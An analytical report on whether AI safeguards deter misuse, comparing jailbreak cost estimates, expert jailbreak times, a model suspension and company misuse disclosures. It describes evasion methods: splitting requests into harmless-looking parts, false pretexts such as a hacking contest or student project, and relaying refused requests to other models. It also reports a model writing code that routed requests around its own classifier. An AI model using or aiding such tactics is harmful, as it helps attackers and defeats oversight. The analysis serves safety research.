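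At these rates, an attacker loses about five accounts to bans, on average, for each successful jailbreak, so an attack that needs ten narrow jailbreaks would use up about 50. A group that buys accounts in bulk could sustain that loss, but few individuals could unless a reseller supplied the accounts.

Attackers can automate much of the retrying. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, measures the strength of safeguards by the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak through automated random search. Attackers who can search this way need money, rather than skill and patience, to get past a safeguard. This helps anyone who can pay, including a novice with modest savings if the search is cheap enough, but not a patient person without money, who still has to write prompts by hand.

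Quick repairs by the developer also favour teams. In the example safety case, the developer retrains its systems every 24 hours to resist newly discovered jailbreaks, and experts judge that a novice cannot benefit from more than three answers a day. A novice with 100 questions would therefore need a working jailbreak on 34 different days, while a team that could use 50 answers a day would need one on only two. The developer could narrow this gap by repairing the flaw after a set number of successful requests, however little time had passed. Clymer and colleagues do something similar in their tests, but only to make them more realistic.

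Repeated attempts become riskier for a large operation when monitors can link them. If 40 employees use the same trick, one detection can let the developer block all of them, and every failed attempt adds to the evidence. Forty unconnected novices using different tricks would not endanger one another this way. A state that wants to hide its interest in a subject risks exposing that interest as well as losing its accounts.

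Account rules can create the same shared risk. If an organization does not give each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organization because of one user's suspicious cybersecurity requests. A group that puts its whole staff on one account therefore risks losing everyone's access at once. Spreading staff across many accounts avoids this, but it requires more identities and leaves more traces that investigators could connect. Repeated attempts thus favour large operations unless the company can link the failures to one campaign, in which case the failures expose the operation.

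### Finding the real numbers

Nobody yet has good values for most of the quantities in the two-class example. Clymer and colleagues would ask experts on the relevant threat to estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the attackers' patience and the success curve without AI. Tests of the model's dangerous abilities would help estimate the success curve with AI and the rate of harmful requests. Only the evasion time comes directly from testing the safeguards.

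A second model, from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), already covers several classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. It estimates the annual damage in nine cyberattack scenarios by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The starting values, for a world with little or no use of AI, come from threat reports, past cases and expert review. To estimate how AI changes those values, the researchers had nine cybersecurity experts discuss one of the scenarios and asked simulated experts, played by language models, about the others.

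Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker has full access to a model's dangerous abilities, either by getting past the safeguards or by using a modified open-weight model. Their model therefore includes several classes of attacker but no friction. Clymer and colleagues model friction for a single class, so someone could combine the two models by giving each of Murray and colleagues' classes its own values for the patience and evasion time that Clymer and colleagues use.

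The combined model would still depend on numbers that experts disagree about. In the discussion Murray and colleagues organized, estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage from an attack, varied much more than estimates of the chances of success. Police and intelligence records could improve estimates of how many people try, though they would miss attackers nobody noticed. Controlled studies can show how much faster novices progress with a model's help, but there are few opportunities to run such a study on a real weapons team.

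Attackers' patience may be the most important unknown in predicting who gives up. If the groups in the two-class example would spend 500 hours on average instead of 2,000, requiring the same 300 hours of evasion would reduce expected harm by just over half, rather than by 24%. AI companies could learn something about patience from their own records by measuring how long users with clearly harmful requests keep trying after the first refusal, how many return after a ban and how many accounts they use. They could also add a delay for a random selection of suspicious accounts and compare how many stop with and without it.

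Those records would need careful reading, because a user who disappears may have given up, moved to an open-weight model or opened an account that the company has not connected to the old one. To tell these apart, companies would have to compare banned accounts with one another and with later attacks, and sort users by their resources as well as by what they asked.

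## How much effort today's safeguards demand

Some testers measure the effort needed to evade safeguards by recording how many hours an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak, and others by running automated attacks and adding up the cost. In the most recent public tests, evading the safeguards on one leading model cost less than $100. The cost is unknown for other models, on which testers found no universal jailbreak.

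### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in each of two models. The earlier model took 10 minutes and the later one more than seven hours, a 40-fold difference. The 10-minute jailbreak needed only a weakness that was already public, whereas the later model required a new method. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack, but gives no figure.

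Seven hours is only a day's work for one specialist, and RAND assumes a skilled individual can spend several weeks on an operation. A safeguard that demands this much effort therefore excludes people for lack of skill rather than lack of time. A state, a gang or a novice with savings could hire someone with the skill, though the novice would risk revealing the plan.

The institute's experts may also have worked faster than outsiders could. When they tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, the company gave them versions of its models without some guardrails, unreleased prototypes, and the reasoning of its monitoring systems. It also switched off some protections so they could attack the others separately.

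Biology is one of the best-defended subjects. The institute found it much easier to jailbreak the same model for other kinds of harmful request, and open-weight models were jailbroken very quickly. Jailbreaking two recent models from different companies in biology took very different amounts of time. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In a public attack competition, capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness between models. The company's effort on its defences mattered most, so a newer model does not automatically bring more friction.

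In spring 2026 the institute's experts found a way past GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in about six hours, according to Digital Today. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over several turns.

### The price of a random search

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* measures the cost in dollars. In mid-2026 its researchers gathered 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random and asked one experienced tester to choose another 500. They tested all 1,500 on leading models from four companies, using harmful requests in five fields and dropping weak combinations early. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75%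 of the 72 requests in at least one field.

The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers estimate that an attacker with their tools would spend about $58 to find one for Grok and $278 for Gemini. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who needs a jailbreak for one particular field has to pay more:

| Field | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
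|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 |
| Biological weapons | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 |

"Over $14,200" is a lower bound. The researchers are 95% confident that someone searching this way would spend at least that much to find a universal jailbreak, if the possible combinations include one at all. The bound also depends on how many combinations they tried, so the models in those cells may not be equally strong.

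Under RAND's budgets, a novice with $1,000 could afford any of the exact prices in the table. The lower bound is more than a skilled individual's $10,000, but a gang with $1 million could pay it 70 times. It is also less than half of the $30,000 limit that Clymer and colleagues set for a novice, so whether novices are priced out again depends on how "novice" is defined.

The biology row supports the case for friction. Random search found no low-effort universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, even the two with weak safeguards in other domains. The expert-chosen combinations also produced none for Grok 4.5 in biology, although they had produced ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. However, the automated grader was least reliable in biology. In a sample checked by people, it had missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks, compared with about a quarter overall.

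These prices cover only the use of the model, not replacement accounts, identity checks or the labour of building the search tools. FAR.AI therefore uses them to compare models, not to estimate what an attacker without its tools would pay.

### Skill and money

The expert's combinations succeeded far more often than the random ones. The raw totals understate the difference, because the expert had half as many tries:

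| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random tries | 63 (6.3%) | 18 (1.8%) |
| Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-chosen tries | 385 (77%) | 231 (46%) |
| Average tries to find one at random | 16 | 56 |
| Average tries to find one with expert choice | 1.3 | 2.2 |

The expert did about 12 times as well per try on Grok and 26 times as well on Gemini, but tries are cheap. If a random search costs $58, an expert who needs almost no search saves less than that. An attacker who has the tools can therefore use money in place of skill on a weakly guarded model.

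The expert's 500 combinations failed on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as the random ones did. FAR.AI found that the expert's choices worked best in fields where random search already did well, with a correlation of 0.93 across the two weaker models. In these tests, skill made existing weaknesses easier to exploit but did not reveal new kinds of weakness.

That result partly reflects the test's design, because the expert had to choose from the same 67 techniques and could not adjust an attack after seeing the model's answers. FAR.AI left out adaptive methods because they cost much more, although they can work better against the strongest safeguards. It tried 1,500 combinations and found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which the UK AI Security Institute's experts had broken in about six hours. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness before FAR.AI's test, and the institute's experts may have had inside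 information. Even so, the contrast suggests that people who can invent an attack are more likely to get past strong safeguards than people who can only search a list. That ability can be bought, but it would cost more than $58.

Knowing how to search for a combination that works also saves money. The estimates assume that the attacker first tries each combination on eight requests and fully tests only those that work at least half the time. Someone who fully tested every combination would pay roughly five to eleven times as much. For cyberattacks on Gemini, the cost would rise from $581 to about $6,200, well beyond RAND's budget for a novice.

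The researchers also sent each request ten times without any jailbreak, to imitate someone who keeps asking. In chemistry and explosives, the areas where they report the outcome, almost every request failed on every model. A novice therefore needs at least a jailbreak copied from someone else, and a widely shared one may no longer work.

### The suspension of Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it aimed to make each jailbreak either narrow or very expensive to produce, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It also monitored for attacks that succeeded and began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate them. Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, the UK institute and several private organizations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, but none found a universal jailbreak.

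SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards shortly after its launch. Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak. A more consequential report came from Amazon, whose researchers got Fable 5 to point out software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The US government learned of Amazon's finding and on 12 June imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

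Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. Its later tests supported part of this argument. Other models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

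The government let a group of US organizations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 went back on sale the next day with a new classifier, which blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. But the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

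The 99% figure measures how hard it is to repeat one known technique, not how long an attacker would need to find a different one. The thousands of hours of testing before the launch are better evidence of the time needed, though some testers may have been looking for narrower weaknesses.

If a universal jailbreak for a model like Fable 5 took 3,000 hours of skilled work, one person working 40 hours a week would need almost a year and a half. Ten people could finish in less than eight weeks, and 100 in under a week, if they could divide the work evenly. A gang or a state could finish within the time RAND allows for one operation, but a skilled individual could not. With safeguards this strong, an attacker's success would depend on resources, whereas a seven-hour jailbreak depends mainly on skill.

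The suspension was a much less targeted form of friction. For almost three weeks, honest users had no access to the model, while anyone who wanted the abilities in Amazon's report could get them elsewhere. Anthropic later reduced some of the everyday friction too, cutting Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It continued to block work, such as virology and toxicology, that could serve either medicine or weapons.

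### Scoring jailbreaks by the effort they save

The dispute over Fable 5 was hard to settle partly because companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is developing its draft severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to fill this gap. The scale runs from CJS-0, for a finding of no practical concern, to CJS-4, for a critical one, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level comes from adding up scores on four axes:

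| Axis | What earns a high score | What earns a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Output that greatly speeds up even experts | Help that existing tools already provide |
| Breadth | The technique works on many kinds of attack | It works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public | It takes months of specialist work to find |

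The last two axes measure friction, as the effort of using a known technique and the effort of obtaining it. A technique can be easy to use but hard to find, or the reverse. The 10-minute jailbreak in the UK institute's tests would score high on discoverability because the weakness it exploited was already public, whereas the seven-hour one would score lower until someone leaked or sold it. A leak can therefore make a jailbreak more severe without any change to the model or the technique.

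Adding the scores also tends to rank jailbreaks that many people could find and use above those that only a strong team could find. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4. A secret jailbreak that unlocks expert-level help with every kind of attack, but is hard to use and took months to find, might score 4 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 9. A public jailbreak that gives modest help with some attacks might score 2 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 12. The public one would rank higher, even if a state could do far more damage with the secret one.

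This ranking makes sense for predicting how many attackers will use a jailbreak, but it is a worse guide to how much harm the most capable attacker could do. Anthropic allows for this by treating the calculated level as a minimum, which reviewers can raise if they think the formula underestimates the risk, for example when a jailbreak will take a long time to fix.

A jailbreak's capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could find the flaw then, the jailbreak would be serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour would score zero for capability gain, which automatically puts the jailbreak at CJS-0. Amazon's technique would presumably be rated CJS-0 too, since other models could do the same work,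 yet it led the government to restrict the model.

### GPT-6 Astra and later models

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans to create meaningful friction" for known biological and chemical threats. It worries less about a single answer getting past one layer of defence because, like Redwood, it expects an attacker to need repeated help tailored to each problem. Its analysis of cyberattacks covers both well-resourced actors and smaller operations.

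OpenAI tested how often the model itself resists known jailbreak prompts when its outer classifiers are switched off:

| Jailbreak prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology | 5.8% refused | 97.3% refused |
| Severe biology | 10.3% refused | 98.2% refused |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% refused | 91.5% refused |

OpenAI expected GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly because it had designed the prompts to beat its earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacking system that had not supplied any of Astra's training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had just learned to recognize them. GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores also help explain FAR.AI's results. By itself, the model complied with most of OpenAI's biology prompts, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the complete product. The two sets of attacks were different, but the classifiers probably provided most of the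 protection.

A refusal rate doesn't measure how much effort an attack takes, because attackers can try again. If each cybersecurity prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra, an attacker who sent ten prompts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore also tests attackers that adapt over several turns, and counts the defence as successful only if it holds through every attempt the attacker is allowed. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test. The classifiers applied to customers' use would reduce an attacker's chances further.

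OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks gives the best indication of what a large budget can achieve. One part of the search used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, counting only the model under attack. In its searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, and it then took steps to block those jailbreaks. Four private testing organizations found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak.

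At an assumed price of $1 an hour, the computing would cost $200,000, which is 20 times RAND's budget for a skilled individual but only a fifth of a gang's. However, that sum covers a whole programme of testing, not the cost of finding one jailbreak. OpenAI's searches also had access to Astra's private reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot see. The private testers received some extra information too, including which layer of the defences had blocked them. The difference in results fits the idea that resources matter against strong safeguards, but OpenAI's advantage may have come from its access as much as its computing budget.

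Stronger safeguards again affected honest users. SecureBio, an outside tester, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also failed to answer 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. OpenAI had warned in *Path to Astra* (2026), published just before the launch, that the safeguards would at first create more friction than it ultimately wanted.

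FAR.AI's July prices do not carry over to newer models such as Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. A newer model can be cheaper to attack even if its safeguards are just as strong. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price for the models, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. An attacker running an automated search pays for every attempt, so halving a model's price halves the cost of searching for a jailbreak, all else equal.

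### The missing measurements for novices and states

Almost all of these tests use experts, and few studies have timed novices or teams with anything like a state's budget. The expert figures probably understate the effort a novice would need, because professional testers know which approaches tend to work, often have inside information and do not have to fear a ban or a police investigation. The tests may also miss attacks that only an effort as large as a state's would find. Even thousands of hours of testing across several organizations is far less than a state could spend by putting 100 specialists on one operation for a year.

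The missing figure for how long a jailbreak takes novices could matter more than the expert time. In the two-class example, novices gave up after an average of 100 hours and well-resourced groups after 2,000. If everyone needed the seven hours measured for experts, the safeguard would prevent only 7% of the novices' successes. If novices needed ten times as long, it would prevent half of them, while the groups, who could hire an expert, would lose less than 1% of theirs.

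Testers could narrow this range by giving the same model and the same harmless stand-in task to people with different skills and resources. Some could have no experience of jailbreaking, some a small budget for automated search, and others several months to work in teams. Testers could also record when people give up, as well as when they succeed, to gather evidence about patience, although a paid volunteer may stop sooner than someone determined to cause harm.

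## What misuse disclosures show about who gets through

Paid testers can measure how hard a safeguard is to evade, but not who tries to evade it in practice. AI companies know more about that because they investigate and ban users who break their rules. Some publish accounts of what those users did, and the published cases include spies, extortionists, police analysts, students and virologists. These cases confirm that well-resourced groups get through, as critics of friction expect, and that some people working alone do too. Whom friction stopped is much harder to learn from these cases.

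### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to match each user's actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, so the sample was not random. They observed 13,873 actions across these accounts.

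Guru and colleagues scored each user's risk from 0 to 100, adding points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any one makes the total zero. They wanted someone who had built working malware to score highly even before there was a known victim. Their score therefore measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

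The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues saw more people with low or middling skill using models during live attacks as well as in preparation for them. The use of AI to find valid accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. Friction could also have contributed. If safeguards had driven away about 60% of the low-risk users and nobody else, the share at medium risk or above would have risen from 33% to 56% with no additional dangerous users. Friction is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Guru and colleagues say that the number of attackers using AI is growing. But the two percentages alone don't show whether the share rose because low-risk users left or because dangerous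 misuse increased.

Technical skill is part of the risk score, so the researchers removed it before checking whether skilled users scored higher on the rest. The correlation was only 0.28, meaning skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in the remaining score. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. Using AI to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network was a better sign of high risk. The 54 users who did this had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

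The weak correlation between skill and risk is good evidence that unskilled attackers can be dangerous once they have a model's help. It doesn't show how many gave up before that point, because the sample contains only people who got far enough to leave a detailed record, so friction may still stop more unskilled attackers than skilled ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 unskilled and 100 skilled people try to misuse a model, and that 10 of the unskilled and 80 of the skilled get substantial help. If the 10 do as much damage on average as the 80, a study of all 90 would find no link between skill and risk, although the skilled people were eight times as likely to get through.

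### States and their contractors

The highest-scoring user, with the maximum score of 100, was GTG-1002, a state-sponsored espionage group that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Dozens of medium-risk users had a range of techniques similar to its 30, but GTG-1002 stood out because it had connected Claude Code to open-source hacking tools. This let the model carry out successive stages of an attack with human input at only a few key moments.

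Anthropic says the group "manipulated" Claude Code into these attacks, but the risk score does not measure how much effort that took. Any advantage GTG-1002 gained by building its own software probably did not last, because by September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that anyone could download free frameworks, such as PentAGI, with much of the same functionality.

GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic links to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, with a particular interest in drone makers. Anthropic describes no refusals that slowed it down. The friction came from antivirus companies. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. Defenders could previously slow such a group by publishing a new detection, because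 its programmers then had to build new tools. AI models can thus help attackers get past friction that has nothing to do with AI companies.

Anthropic gives more detail about refusals in its cases on propaganda, surveillance and conventional weapons:

| User | What Claude refused | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| A user linked to Chinese police | A weekly report for suppressing unrest | The user prompted again and got guidance naming ten citizens to "control" |
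| An Iranian malware developer | Nine of ten openly malicious requests | The developer split the work into harmless-looking web tasks |
| A Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic | Naming real people as militants | The propagandist attributed the claims to anonymous sources |
| A Turkish firm's election platform for Malaysia | Material for political defamation | The firm negotiated milder wording |
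| A recruiter targeting Uyghurs in Syria | Covert interrogation, fake personas on a large scale | Claude still helped with profiles and recruitment messages |
| A weapons team in Yemen | Many requests about missile guidance | The team hid its purpose and split the work across sessions |

Most of these users dropped the most explicit version of their request but kept the same goal. Splitting a task into harmless-looking parts costs almost nothing, but the user has to know which parts to ask for and how to fit them together. This kind of friction therefore favours people who understand the work, whether or not they have money.

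The team in Yemen, for example, already had rocket hardware and used Claude in place of software engineers, with separate copies of the model writing, researching and reviewing code. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the team had built simulation tools that worked offline without Claude.

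Anthropic's ban also came too late in Mali, where one consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards and can produce a dossier on any phone number without requiring a warrant. The ban interrupted the design work, but the finished platform runs on local models. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said the company had seen other users move to open-source models when its safeguards or bans caused too much friction.

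OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a refusal that hardly delayed a state operation. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who is now prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. The wider programme had at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running on its own computers.

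The refusal therefore delayed the operation by about two weeks at most. But the campaign achieved very little. None of the YouTube videos OpenAI found had more than four views by late November, and by the user's own count, social media companies removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. ChatGPT's help might have improved the plan but would not have given the videos an audience.

State hackers have also got past refusals with simple excuses. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a China-linked group had asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a computer system it had already broken into. Gemini declined to give details. The group then claimed to be taking part in a hacking contest, got useful answers and reused the excuse for phishing and other attacks. An Iranian state group, TEMP.Zagros, posed as a student with a university project to finish. Neither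 excuse required a state's budget, so these cases are not evidence that state resources helped the groups get through.

The Russian military hackers APT28 used Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, through Hugging Face, so friction on Gemini or ChatGPT could not have affected their operation. Their malware prompted the model to write commands for collecting documents from victims' computers. It was the first malware Google had seen query a language model during a live operation.

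### Gangs and small teams

GTG-10007 is hard to place in any of RAND's classes because its results resemble the work of a large professional team, but two of its operators were undergraduates. The operators, who spoke Chinese and were probably based in Changsha, targeted about 50 organizations, including government agencies in several regions. AI agents searched for software flaws around the clock and in one month found more than a dozen possible new ones in network equipment.

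The two students already had relevant training, however. Both studied in a school of computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not name a state employer. The only friction it mentions is the eventual bans. If the students had little money, the case suggests that trained people can now run a large operation cheaply, but it is not evidence that untrained people can.

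The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates show less understanding of the systems they attacked. They typically gave Claude a general goal, such as getting data out of a system, and left it to work out how. After breaking into a software provider, one affiliate used AI agents to do nearly all the work of extracting data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. At an airline, affiliates reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. One attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to companies the attacker was extorting.

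These affiliates ran some of their attacks using victims' AI keys, but they were often careless. One operator exposed the address of a server used in the attacks and several passwords for automated Telegram accounts. A state service would probably have avoided such mistakes, so gangs may be overrepresented among the attackers companies catch.

Criminals using ChatGPT have split up their requests, as the users in Anthropic's cases did. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Russian-speaking criminals who could not get ChatGPT to write malware directly. They asked instead for components, such as code that reads the passwords stored in a browser, and probably assembled the malware themselves. OpenAI found no evidence that its models gave them abilities they could not have got from public sources.

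That finding is more than a year old, and later evidence points the other way. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, the first such exploit it believed an attacker had developed with AI. It let anyone with a stolen password bypass the second login step in a popular administration tool. The attackers were criminals who planned to use it against many targets at once, though Google may have stopped them by finding it first. Google did not think they had used Gemini and did not identify the model, so the case does not show how much friction they faced.

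Fraud requires much less from a model. Scam centres in Cambodia and Myanmar used ChatGPT mainly to translate messages, write advertisements and organize their offices. Refusals add little friction because honest businesses make the same requests. OpenAI found that large scam centres often tried to restart after a ban, changing only some of their behaviour. A few were still easy to identify, as when a worker in Cambodia gave their occupation as "scammer" while asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

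### People working alone

Anthropic's cases also include people with few apparent resources. In Bangladesh's Gaibandha District, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 fake news headlines and 300 false stories in Bengali. Anthropic found matching videos on several social media channels, but no evidence that they had spread further. The French-speaking hacktivist who attacked political parties with stolen keys did much more damage while working alone, but was a capable programmer.

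Another person, in Kenya, produced political posts in batches of 50 and told Claude to make them look like spontaneous public comments. Anthropic discovered this after OpenAI tipped it off about someone who kept returning to OpenAI's platform. If this was the same person, OpenAI's bans had not ended the activity, and the person was also using a second company's model.

These people got through because no single headline or post looks dangerous. Their cases support the view that friction does little to separate well-resourced attackers from others when the work consists of many harmless-looking requests. The cases are poor evidence about novices who want help with a weapon, because they would have to ask about subjects that classifiers screen closely.

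### Biologists behind relays

Anthropic's five biological cases all involve working scientists rather than novices, and Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It published the cases because the research could help someone make a weapon as well as a medicine, and because the scientists got around its regional restrictions.

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through computers in the United States and used a service that kept no record of the content.

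The platform's developer treated Anthropic's blocks as a customer service problem and had the platform send requests Claude was likely to refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to shut down the relays, but the operator was back within days. The developer then had the platform send biology requests to more permissive models and tested that requests Claude would reject never reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer presented the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

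The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the original grant request, so the safeguard worked as Anthropic designed it to. How much the virologists lost depends on how good the competitor's model was, which Anthropic does not report. The project continued, and Claude later helped edit the project's research papers.

The safeguards hindered a second researcher more. This person was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, and also worked from an unsupported region and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's classifiers blocked the work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which are in its weakest class. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited help, mostly clerical assistance with analysing data and planning studies. Friction did not stop this patient expert, but it seems to have substantially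 reduced what they gained.

In a third case, the safeguards did not intervene. A reseller's customer had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis, experiments and statistical plan. The project concerned how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable the immune system. The classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The safeguards also interfered little in the remaining two cases, which concerned toxins.

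The absence of novices from the case studies could mean that friction works, as its supporters might argue, but it could also mean that hardly any novices tried, or that Anthropic stopped some and didn't think them worth a case study. Anthropic expects its safeguards to catch users who openly state a wish to cause harm, which it regards as a sign that someone is not very sophisticated, and says it would report them to the authorities. If an untrained person asked for a bioweapon, was refused and left, the safeguard would have succeeded, but there would be little to describe in a case study.

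### Why Fable and Mythos are nearly absent

Only one case of misuse that Anthropic reported, a distillation case, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. For the hacking cases, Anthropic points to safeguards that "greatly reduce" what attackers can do with the stronger models. Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's hacking abilities, which is direct evidence for this. The bird flu case shows a similar effect on an individual scientist, though it dates from May, before Fable 5 was on sale.

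People also had little time to misuse the two models. Anthropic's cases run from December 2025 to August 2026. Fable 5 was available for three days in June and then from 1 July, or about 65 of those 274 days. The surveillance cases end in July, when it had been available for about five weeks. Investigators also need time to notice a pattern and trace the accounts, so they may not have finished investigating misuse that began in the summer. The study of 832 banned accounts ended in March and could not have included Fable 5.

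Mythos 5 was available only to trusted partners, so most attackers never had an account and never encountered its refusals. The lack of reported misuse is therefore better evidence for restricting access than for adding friction to a public model.

Many attackers may not have needed either model. Older models, which are usually cheaper, can rewrite news stories, sort social media posts and search stolen files for passwords. An absence of cases involving a model is therefore strong evidence for its safeguards only if many attackers wanted to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company reports 40 cases spread evenly over the nine months, and that Fable's safeguards made no difference. If attackers chose Fable half the time when it was on sale, about five cases should involve it, and the chance of seeing none would be below 1%. If they chose it only a tenth of the time, about one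 case should involve it, and the chance of seeing none would be 38%.

Anthropic may also have missed some misuse. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, which should make misuse easier to find than on services that keep no data. But US agencies reported in their advisory on distillation that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5, while Anthropic's account of Moonshot does not mention Fable. The two accounts may cover different periods or rest on different evidence. Either way, a company's list of cases can leave out misuse that others know about.

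Short availability and restricted access certainly limited the number of cases, and the Zhipu case shows that the safeguards deterred at least one capable organization. To judge how much the safeguards mattered, outsiders would need to know how many people tried to misuse Fable 5 and failed. A large number would make the safeguards a more likely explanation for the few cases, while a small one would suggest that attackers had not yet turned to the model or did not need it.

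### Who is missing from the disclosures

Disclosures leave out nearly everyone friction stopped. Someone who gives up after two refusals does not build malware or run a network of fake accounts, so there is little to report. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and describes them as the most notable and novel it has found. OpenAI calls its cases involving users linked to the Chinese government a "limited snapshot".

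Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two companies each publish ten cases, eight involving well-resourced groups and two involving novices. At each company, 1,000 novices tried to misuse the model. At the first, 980 gave up. At the second, only 100 gave up, but most of the other 900 did too little damage to become a case study. Readers could not tell from the published cases that friction stopped 98% of the novices at the first company and 10% at the second.

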